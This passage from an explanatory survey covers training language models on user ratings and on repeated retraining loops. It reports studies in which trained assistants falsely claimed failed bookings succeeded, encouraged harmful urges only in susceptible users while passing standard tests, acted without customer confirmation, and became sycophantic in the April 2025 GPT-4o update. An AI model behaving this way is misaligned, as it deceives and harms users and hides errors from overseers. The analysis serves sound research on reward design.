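Carroll had earlier helped lead a study of feedback from users instead of paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on good and bad ratings from users simulated by other language models. The simulations covered four kinds of conversation.

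In one experiment, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it continued as if there had been no error, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea.

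The researchers then had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead. The filter was worse at recognising this subtler behaviour, so some examples of it remained in the training data.

#### How 2% of users can be enough

In another setting, users told an assistant acting as a therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to act on the urge, and users' descriptions of themselves contained clues to which group they were in. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving the rest sound advice.

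A small calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose encouragement raises the chance of a good rating by 50 percentage points among the susceptible 2% and lowers it by 50 points among everyone else. Encouraging all users would change average approval by

0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 50 = −48 points

Encouraging only the susceptible users would add 1 point. If the model can tell the groups apart, the other 98% of ratings come from users who never encounter the harmful behaviour, so those ratings do not discourage it.

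The same selectivity makes the problem hard to find. Williams and colleagues gave the model standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When 2% of users were susceptible, its scores did not differ from the original model's. They also mixed existing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

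The study shows that models can learn such behaviour in training, but not how often they would do so with real users. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and decided how the simulated users would respond. They acknowledge that one of the four settings, in which a harmful choice always led to a good experience, was unrealistic.

#### Acting without confirmation

A newer experiment shows that a model can drop a step that matters to users even when the reward does not depend on their opinions. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to handle retail requests from simulated customers. A program rewarded the model if the shop's database ended in the right state. During training, the customers stated every detail clearly.

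The researchers then hid parts of the customers' replies behind a marker for inaudible speech. When the hidden part was the customer's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. The trained agent went ahead 78% of the time.

The reward probably explains this. If a customer wants the change anyway, an agent that acts without waiting for a "yes" leaves the database in the same state as one that waits. Both get the same reward, so training does not favour waiting. But a real customer whose reply did not come through might have said no.

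This was a side finding in a single simulated shop, and Bao and colleagues list the lack of a reward for confirmation among the limitations of their benchmarks. The database check measured whether the final result was correct, but not whether the agent had permission. A customer who receives the expected order may never learn that the agent acted without permission.

### Answers that people enjoy

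Real users' feedback can favour a pleasant tone over substance. When Meta trained its assistant to earn heart reactions, the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues read samples of the responses and found that the main visible change was a more cheerful tone, with little change in length.

They also traced the model's farewells to the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The model learned to say goodbye even when the user showed no sign of leaving. In one conversation, it answered several gibberish messages with repeated goodbyes.

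| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The same change produced about 2,100 more messages containing "bye". Users gave no heart to most of these messages, but any message was unlikely to get one, so even a weak association between "bye" and hearts was enough to change the model's style.

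Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores. A farewell could then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not in the middle of a conversation, provided the helpfulness model can distinguish the two cases.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

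OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

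Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect when a company combines them. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main reward, but 0.6 higher on rewards that reflect what users like. Training favours flattery once those rewards make up more than 25% of the total weight. Two changes that each contribute 15% would pass if tested separately, but together they would exceed that threshold. These figures are invented, as OpenAI did not disclose its weights.

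OpenAI had tested the new version before release, and the results of its standard tests were generally good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, people seemed to like it. The A/B tests relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they shared much of the added reward's bias towards what users enjoyed. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

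Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and had warned against releasing it. The investigation also found that users had returned more often to this version and that management had put engagement first.

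By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

Its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account a few days later, OpenAI promised to:

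- block releases over problems such as deception, hallucination (made-up information), unreliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release;
- improve its automated tests and A/B tests;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

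Measuring long-term satisfaction can help with flattery that people later tire of or regret, but it does little about errors they never discover. Letting an expert block a release is more useful for those errors, provided the expert can see them.

The episode does not show how much the ratings reward contributed on its own, because OpenAI released several changes together. Some worrying behaviour also predated the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, describes messages that company leaders received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

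Some users liked an agreeable model. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o the following month. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day and that some fans were protesting, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. Such users could sincerely give high ratings to a model whose agreement was not always good for them.

### When ratings track correctness

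Ratings do carry information. OpenAI added them to the reward because, as it wrote, a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". In the model at the start of this section, users approve 84% of correct answers and 64% of wrong ones. A thumbs-up therefore raises the chance that an answer is correct from 70% to 75%. A thumbs-down raises the chance that it is wrong from 30% to 49%, which makes it useful for finding errors to investigate.

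People can also be fairly good judges when they have a way to test an answer. In Wen and colleagues' programming study, evaluators approved fewer than a third of the original model's wrong programs. Their judgements correlated with full correctness (0.49), but more strongly with passing the two simplest tests (0.59), which evaluators could easily check.

The rerun of the reading experiment is more encouraging. Chandna and colleagues showed the passage to a reward model trained on general human preferences, and optimising that model's score raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. Preferences can therefore teach a model to answer correctly when the judge has the relevant material and can use it. But a language model can read a long passage each time it scores an answer, which few users would do before pressing a button.

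A reward model trained on users' heart reactions can fail to learn factual accuracy when users cannot check the answers. Han and colleagues found that people often gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, but the reward model trained on those hearts was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses.

The value of a rating thus depends on the task and on what the user can check before giving it:

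| Task | What the user can usually check | What a good rating can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A picture or a rewritten letter | Whether the result is what they wanted | Little, if their own taste is the standard |
| A summary of a text they know well | Whether it matches what they remember | Details they have forgotten |
| A program they run immediately | Whether it works on the inputs they try | Errors on other inputs |
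| A fact they do not know | Whether it sounds plausible | Whether it is true |
| A booking made through a tool | What the assistant reports | Whether the booking exists |
| Advice on health, money or relationships | Whether it seems sensible and kind | Consequences that appear later |

A company could give ratings more weight for tasks near the top of this table than for those near the bottom. It would still have to check whether the link between ratings and correctness changes within each task. A strong link in last year's logs may not hold for a newer model, because training on the ratings may favour errors that users miss. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators misjudged 31% of programs before the model was trained and 46% afterwards, even though they could run the code both times.

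## How repeated retraining shifts the data

A deployed model influences the data used to train its successor. Researchers call this influence *performativity*. Users who get poor answers may stop coming back or take some of their questions elsewhere. The log also contains no reactions to answers the model never gave. Small effects can accumulate in a *retraining loop*, the repeated cycle of deployment, logging and training. Many of these effects would occur even if every user reported every error.

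### Who stays

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant. Half of them ask easy questions, which it answers correctly 90% of the time, and half ask hard ones, which it answers correctly 50% of the time. In each round, 95% of users return after a correct answer and 75% after a wrong one. These figures are invented. The share of each group that returns is

- Easy questions: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 93%
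- Hard questions: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 85%

The gap widens with every round:

| Rounds completed | Users with easy questions | Users with hard questions | Hard questions as a share of traffic | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 70% |
| 5 | 348 | 222 | 39% | 74% |
| 10 | 242 | 98 | 29% | 78% |
| 20 | 117 | 19 | 14% | 84% |

After ten rounds, average accuracy has risen by eight percentage points, although the model has not changed. Even a company that checked live answers perfectly would record this rise unless it measured accuracy separately for each kind of question.

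Training on this traffic gives hard questions less weight. Suppose an update would raise accuracy on easy questions by 3 points and lower it on hard ones by 5. The update would lower average accuracy by 1 point for the original users but raise it by about 0.7 points for the users who remain after ten rounds. The company would reject the update at the start and accept it later, and people with hard questions would then leave slightly faster.

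*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) analyses a general form of this feedback, in which people are less likely to stay if their group's average error is high. A model that initially serves all groups about equally well can become unfair if developers repeatedly minimise the average error across all users. The paper proposes limiting the error of the worst-served group instead.

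The mix of traffic matters because real models have limited capacity and data, so training trades accuracy on some questions for accuracy on others. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) points out that changing how often a case appears does not change the best prediction for that case. A model with unlimited capacity and data could therefore learn hard questions equally well whether they made up 50% or 29% of the log. Even that model could not learn from questions that had disappeared from the log altogether.

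#### Losing the users who notice errors

People are more likely to leave over an error if they notice it. The 75% return rate in the example could arise if users noticed 40% of errors, 45% of users who noticed an error came back, and users who missed one returned as often as users who got a correct answer. If nobody noticed errors, users who got wrong answers would return at the same rate as users who got correct ones, and the mix would stay the same.

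Departures can therefore lower the detection rate. Suppose the people with hard questions are 250 experts, who notice 80% of errors, and 250 novices, who notice none. In each round, 75% of the experts and 95% of the novices return. After ten rounds, about 14 experts and 150 novices remain. The group's detection rate has fallen from 40% to 7%, even though the model still gets half of their questions wrong.

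#### New users and short tests

New users limit the shift but don't remove it. If 50 people with easy questions and 50 with hard ones join every round, the audience settles at about 714 people with easy questions and 333 with hard ones. Hard questions then make up 32% of traffic, and average accuracy is 77%.

*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) studies a similar balance between arrivals and departures. Ma, who works at Yelp, uses a purely theoretical model in which recommendations succeed 75% of the time for half of newcomers and 25% of the time for the other half. Some people in each half are more tolerant of poor recommendations. If tolerance is equally common in both halves, Ma's formulas imply that people from the half with the higher success rate make up 75% of active users. The success rate measured across active users is then 62.5%,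 compared with 50% for the average newcomer.

A short A/B test measures a new algorithm on the audience that the old one retained. Suppose an update raises the success rate for badly served users from 25% to 50% and lowers it for the others from 75% to 68%. In Ma's model, the results would be:

| | Old algorithm | Update, short test | Update, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate among active users | 62.5% | 63.5% | 61.0% |
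| Users who leave per period | 14.1% | 13.7% | 14.6% |
| Success rate for the average newcomer | 50% | 59% | 59% |

The short test favours the update, but the number of users eventually falls by 4%. Ma measures success by the size of the long-run audience, so by that standard the test was misleading. However, the update serves the average newcomer better. A company that judged the update by its long-run audience would reject it because it drives away some of the well-served users who dominate that audience.

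#### Losing users to competitors

Users may leave for a competitor, which then learns from them instead. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which each person has a favourite platform. People use their favourite with probability τ, and otherwise use whichever platform makes the smallest error for them. Each platform trains only on data from the people who choose it.

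Narang and colleagues prove that when τ is at least one half, such a market can leave a platform with an arbitrarily large error on the whole population, even if one model could serve everyone well. Their proof uses an example in which the platform makes no errors on its own users. They call this the *overspecialization trap*, because the platform cannot learn to serve people it never sees, and those people have no reason to start using it. Missing feedback does not cause the trap, since each platform learns the correct answer for everyone who uses it.

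The theorem shows that such markets can exist, but not that they are common. Narang and colleagues used census records of 38,221 people in Alabama to simulate five platforms predicting whether each person had a job. They grouped people with similar characteristics and assigned each group a favourite platform. One platform was only about 60% accurate on the whole population, roughly 18 percentage points below a model trained on everyone.

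They then let that platform ask its competitors' models questions from the whole population and train on the replies. Its accuracy rose to about 78%, and in a related test, 50 such questions produced most of the gain. They found similar patterns with film ratings and product reviews. The proofs cover only simple linear models, although a small neural network behaved in much the same way. The method also depends on competitors giving good answers, since the platform learns their mistakes too.

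### What users ask

People can also keep using an assistant but change what they ask it. Someone who catches it making mistakes about tax may use it only for recipes afterwards. The log then shifts towards easy questions even though no users have left, so the change does not show up in retention figures.

Most research on retraining loops consists of theorems and simulations, but Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) observed how people adapt to a chatbot in real use. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, they analysed 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users and separated each opening request into the task and the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you".

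Long-term users kept bringing new types of task, about 65 per 100 sessions, but their wording settled within about five sessions into two to four patterns, which differed from person to person. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became more varied again.

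The steady growth in new tasks is some evidence against a rapid narrowing of what people ask, although consecutive requests did become more alike. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether answers were correct, so it is unclear from their results whether people gave up on the tasks that went badly. A new model learns mostly from requests whose wording people picked up while using an older one. People whose early wording was more varied also kept using the service for longer, so they contribute more to the log. This correlation between varied wording and longer use may have other causes.

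### Which answers the model tries

Retraining is often *greedy*, meaning that each new model favours whatever has scored best so far and does not deliberately try alternatives. Suppose an assistant can give a pharmacy's closing time from memory, with 70% accuracy, or look it up, with 90% accuracy. Suppose also that every user truthfully reports whether the answer was right. The assistant tries each method once, then always uses the one with the better record.

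There is a 10% chance that the first lookup fails and a 70% chance that the first answer from memory is right, so both happen 7% of the time. In that case, looking up has a recorded success rate of zero. Memory has at least one success, so its rate always stays above zero and the assistant never looks up a closing time again. More sessions would not help, because all of them would use memory. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), researchers have known about this weakness of greedy choice for decades. Occasionally looking up the time anyway would fix it.

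A language model usually shifts its probabilities gradually instead of switching outright. How far it shifts depends on the penalty for diverging from a starting model, and on whether that starting model stays the same. In the earlier calculation with impatient users, one round of training cut the share of lookups from 30% to 9%. If the company measures divergence from the original model in every round, the share stays there. If it measures divergence from the latest model, the odds in favour of memory rise by a factor of 4.2 each time:

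| Rounds of training | Lookups, penalty tied to the original model | Lookups, penalty tied to the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 0.03% |

At Cursor's reported pace of about five hours per round, five rounds would take about a day. If the company then corrected the reward, the model would have only about three lookups per 10,000 sessions from which to relearn the habit.

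*NOVA* (2026) proves a more general result about systems that retrain on their own accepted outputs. Without a permanent base distribution to anchor retraining, the system can stop exploring an option it initially had some chance of trying. Such an anchor keeps the system exploring, but it also limits how far the model can move towards better answers.

### When users and the model adapt to each other

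Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, combine limited exploration with changes in user behaviour. Their theoretical model has three forces:

- users strategically adapt their behaviour;
- the prompting interface obscures what users intend;
- the company retrains the AI greedily, without considering the value of trying something new.

The analysis focuses on the favourable case in which the AI's objective matches its users' goals, so any failure comes from the adaptation process and not from conflicting goals.

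A small invented game illustrates the difficulty. Users write short or detailed prompts, and the AI gives generic or tailored answers. Both sides receive the same score:

| | Generic answer | Tailored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 6 | 3 |
| Detailed prompt | 5 | 9 |

Suppose users write short prompts and the AI gives generic answers. If only the users switch to detailed prompts, the score falls to 5 because the AI ignores the extra detail. If only the AI switches to tailored answers, the score falls to 3 because it has to guess what users want. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing alone. Detailed prompts with tailored answers are a better equilibrium, but a company training on a log of short prompts would keep finding that generic answers work best.

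Banihashem and colleagues find two ways in which retraining can fail. In one, limited exploration causes the system to settle at an outcome worse than the best equilibrium. This happens with positive, though possibly small, probability in every instance of their model.

The other failure is *model deterioration*, in which the system ends up strictly worse than it started. It occurs in a "non-degenerate subset" of instances, so it does not require finely tuned conditions. The game above shows how two sensible changes can lower the score. Suppose users begin with detailed prompts and the AI gives generic answers, for a score of 5. Users notice that the detail is wasted and shorten their prompts. Meanwhile, the company trains the AI on the old detailed prompts, and it switches to tailored answers. Short prompts with tailored answers score 3. In this game both sides would soon change again, but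 the systems Banihashem and colleagues describe settle at the worse outcome.

The three forces do not include missing feedback, so these failures would add to the problems caused by users' silence. The assumption of shared goals is also optimistic for a company whose reward counts an error as a success when the user believes it.

### Retraining on the outputs people select

Users also influence later models by choosing which outputs to share, copy or upvote. Suppose a model gives a cautious answer half the time and a confident one half the time. Users see two random answers and keep one, choosing the confident answer 60% of the time when the two differ. The next model reproduces the mix of answers that users kept. After ten rounds of retraining, 89% of answers are confident, and after twenty rounds 99% are. Users' mild preference almost eliminates cautious answers, whether or not the confident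 ones are correct.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse a loop with two stages of selection. The model's owner first selects outputs for training, and the public then selects from the new model's outputs, which join the data for later rounds. Each side has fixed tastes and is more likely to pick what it likes better. The analysis assumes that every new model reproduces its training data exactly and that the original data eventually become a negligible share of the total. The theorems describe what survives:

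| Favourite outputs of the owner and the public | What survives in the long run |
|---|---|
| Identical | The shared favourites |
| Partly the same | Only the favourites they share |
| Entirely different | Those of the owner's favourites that the public likes best |

Truth affects the outcome only if the owner or the public can recognise it and prefers it. If both find a correct answer slightly less appealing than another, the correct answer eventually disappears.

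The owner's advantage in the last row depends on how strongly the public's choices influence the next model. When people choose from many outputs, each stage multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to e^r, where r is that side's score for the output. If both stages fully shaped the next model, the output with the highest combined score would come to dominate, regardless of who chose first. For example, an output that scores 0.9 with the owner and 1 with the public would displace one that scores 1 with the owner and 0 with the public.

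Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides have different favourites, no process of this kind can simultaneously keep the content that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence and reach an outcome independent of the starting model.

The paper's simulations used points on a plane and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For GPT-2, the preferences were about the number of words in a response. When both sides wanted four words, responses reached that length within ten rounds. When preferences conflicted, responses settled at around four words. This result is harder to interpret, because it fits the theorem if the owner wanted three or four words, but the paper also gives the owner's preferred range as one to three.

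Users' tastes may also change as they get used to a model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that users' preferences move towards the latest model's average output in each round. They prove that if training uses only outputs that users selected, an output with a large enough initial advantage eventually becomes the only one the model produces. By then users' tastes match it perfectly, so their satisfaction is at its maximum whichever output it is.

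If every round includes enough fixed reference data, the system settles at a single stable mixture, whatever its starting point. The proof holds only up to a certain share of user-selected data, and that limit falls as users choose more decisively. In experiments, small image and text models behaved as the theory predicted. Reference data can keep a model from narrowing to one output, but they favour correct answers only if they are accurate.

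### When retraining converges on something useful

Feedback loops do not always lead away from quality. Hardt studies predictive models and assumes that the average outcome for a case x is

α × f\*(x) + β × h(x)

Here h is the deployed model's prediction and f\* is a *stable signal*, which does not depend on the model. For example, people may watch a video longer both because it is good and because the platform predicted a long watch time and displayed the video prominently.

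If each new model learns to predict these outcomes accurately, then

next prediction = α × f\* + β × current prediction

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.7. The influence of the first model shrinks by 30% in each round, to less than 3% of its original size after ten rounds. The predictions settle at 0.2 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.67 times f\*, which ranks the videos by quality even though the model's influence was much stronger than quality's. If β is 1 or more, this simple procedure does not converge, but Hardt proves that a sufficiently strong penalty on large predictions makes it converge.

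However, if users approve of convincing answers whichever model produces them, the stable signal includes convincingness as well as correctness. Retraining then converges on a mixture of what is correct and what looks correct. Hardt's result also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, which may not happen if some groups of users leave completely.

A stable outcome may not be the best one available. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proves this for a simple regression problem. Retraining finds the best solution if the deployed model shifts only the average of the data, but not if the model also changes the spread.

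### The difference from model collapse

*Model collapse* usually refers to a loss of variety or quality when models train on the unfiltered output of earlier models. One cause is chance, which can remove a response even if nobody dislikes it. If a model gives a certain response 1% of the time, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of missing it. A new model trained only on a sample without the response will not learn it, and later models cannot recover it from that model's output.

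The shifts described above have other causes. In the retention example, traffic changes because people leave, without any training on generated text. In the example of cautious and confident answers, users' choices remove variety, and larger samples would not prevent this. Adding human-written text can restore variety, but it does not bring back users who left or reveal that users believed a wrong answer.

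Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to the disappearance of rare data. In one experiment it discusses, a small language model was trained repeatedly on its own output, and its prediction error levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, but it does not meet some of the other definitions.

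Foffano's *Lost in Retraining* reports that most studies of models retrained on their own output find a decline in diversity that ends in collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of the catastrophic predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all earlier data after each round and train only on the newest model's output. They consider the loss of rare data a more serious danger.

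Keeping old data also partly offsets changes in traffic. In the retention example, hard questions make up 29% of the latest traffic after ten rounds. If the company trained on the initial logs combined with those from all ten rounds, hard questions would make up 41% of the training data.

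## Getting more information from what users do

Reducing a user's response to a 0 or 1 discards most of what it reveals. Someone who writes that a chart's vertical axis needs a label has explained how to fix the answer, but a thumbs-down would show only that they disliked it. Companies can try to use the content of such messages, correct for some users reacting more readily than others, or record more kinds of behaviour.

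### Learning from follow-up messages

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied follow-up messages in WildChat and in logs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. They read just over 100 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. They looked for praise and four other kinds of feedback: rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake, explaining how to correct one, and asking for something that was missing.

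Such feedback was common in long conversations. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. But GPT-4o-mini, an older model, detected only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Users rarely gave praise, and it was not always a sign of a good answer. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the Chatbot Arena logs, many of these prompts came from people who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and praised it when it did what they asked. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints.

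They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn a complaint. In one version it saw only the original prompt, and in another it also saw the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they trained the models on new answers to random prompts, and with KTO, which makes a model more likely to give praised answers and less likely to give criticised ones. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat. Higher scores are better.

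| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | **28.7** | **56.2** |
| New answers to criticised prompts, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised prompts, complaint shown | **6.86** | **6.32** | 23.4 | 31.8 |

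The new answers that used the complaints gave the best results on the short questions but did worse than the other new answers on the complex ones. Training on the Chatbot Arena logs gave similar results, except that the complaints did not help Mistral on MT-Bench either.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Data about specific failures may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. Alternatively, the training may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts when a request already spells out what the user wants. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan. A model trained to give the vegan recipe in reply to the first message would learn to assume a preference that most people asking for pasta do not have.

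### Self-distillation

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use follow-up messages without writing new answers. Their method, a form of *self-distillation*, uses the model as its own teacher:

1. The model answers a prompt, and the user replies.
2. The training program shows the same model the prompt again, this time with the user's reply included as a hint.
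3. The program calculates how likely the model now is to produce each token of its original answer.
4. An update makes a token more likely if the hint raised its probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

The score for each token is a *log-ratio*:

log P(token | prompt, user's reply, earlier tokens) − log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The assistant answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words. With invented probabilities, the hint might lower the chance of continuing after "yes" from 60% to 6%. The log-ratio is log(0.06 / 0.6) ≈ −2.3, so training strongly discourages the continuation. If the chance of "yes" rises from 50% to 55%, its score is only about +0.1, and training hardly changes it. The method can therefore correct part of an answer while leaving the rest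 nearly unchanged, which a single thumbs-down cannot do.

The researchers tested this on WildChat conversations, which contain answers from older ChatGPT models. They started with about 20,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Around 6,000 consisted of one prompt and one answer, with no reply to learn from, so they dropped those. They also trained on 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were as follows:

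| Test | Before training | Conversations selected for feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

MMLU-Pro consists of questions with known answers, so it comes closest to measuring correctness. Training on selected conversations raised the score by 0.8 points, while training on random ones left it practically unchanged. The scores of three other models trained on the selected conversations changed by at most 0.3 points. The models apparently learned more from user replies about how to respond than about facts.

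This fits the theory behind the method. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the log-ratio for a whole answer equals the user's hidden satisfaction with it, apart from a normalising term. If a false answer satisfies the user, the method provides no training signal to correct it.

The scores were close to zero when the next message was unrelated to the answer, such as when a user asked for an email and then for the product of two numbers. Occasionally they were slightly positive, because the model often treats a change of topic as neutral or mildly good evidence about its previous answer. If the model gives a wrong closing time and the user believes it and moves on to another question, training could therefore slightly reinforce the error.

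The method can also adapt quickly to one person. In a test with a simulated user who preferred concise, casual summaries, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 replies. The researchers warn that users could exploit this to steer a model towards misleading or unsafe answers, since the method cannot distinguish harmful requests for change from helpful ones.

Later work on agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, has found further limits. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports only modest gains from using feedback purely as a hint, and proposes also training the model to predict the feedback. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) recommends a related method for errors that a model can recognise afterwards, such as malformed tool calls, but makes no claim about failures that the model cannot diagnose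 even then.

### The dispute over noisy feedback

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that complaints are more useful than earlier results suggested, and that automated judges have missed the improvement. To test this, they planted four types of error in answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, giving 2,000 faulty answers. For example, they removed a condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones.

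They then asked two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, to improve the answers with or without feedback from a simulated user. Another model checked whether each revision had fixed the error.

| What the simulated user revealed | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| That something was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
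| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Even a bare statement that the answer was wrong helped, and the smaller model benefited most from details. But the simulated user always knew there was an error, so the experiment measures how much a complaint helps once someone has found a mistake. It does not test how often real users would find one.

The researchers also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They first removed feedback that reflected only one person's wishes, as in the vegan pasta example, because training on it could make answers worse for other people. This left only 48% of the complaints. With these complaints, the larger model resolved 89% of the issues, compared with 70% without them. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

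A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions made with and without feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had resolved a real complaint, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. For planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. Ties counted as mistakes, so a judge choosing at random among the three verdicts would score about 33%.

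Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble recognising improvements that similar models could not make alone. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error by itself, and 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. Judges also seemed to favour changes of style, which were more common in revisions made without feedback, while feedback led to more changes of substance.

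This plausibly explains one of Liu and colleagues' results. They used a reward model to compare new answers written with and without the complaint. The model rated the answer written with the complaint higher in only 19% of cases when its input left out the complaint, and in 48% when its input included it.

Their training results are harder to explain this way. The same GPT-4 judge scored both benchmarks, yet training with complaints raised scores on one and lowered them on the other. The judge may have missed more improvements on the harder questions, but that would have to explain why Mistral scored 32 on WildBench instead of 52. A tendency to guess at unstated wishes could also explain the drop.

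The two sides tested different things. Liu and colleagues trained models and relied on a judge to score them, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked individual repairs without training a model. On real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' automatic check agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The check also measured whether a revision addressed the complaint, so a revision could pass and still be wrong if the user was mistaken. The self-distillation results show that training on complaints can help, though most of the gains were on tests of style and instruction following. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to train on complaints and score the resulting models on questions with verified answers.

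### Correcting for who reacts

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for the fact that the users who react are not typical. It weights each reaction in inverse proportion to its chance of appearing in the log, as described earlier for thanks and complaints.

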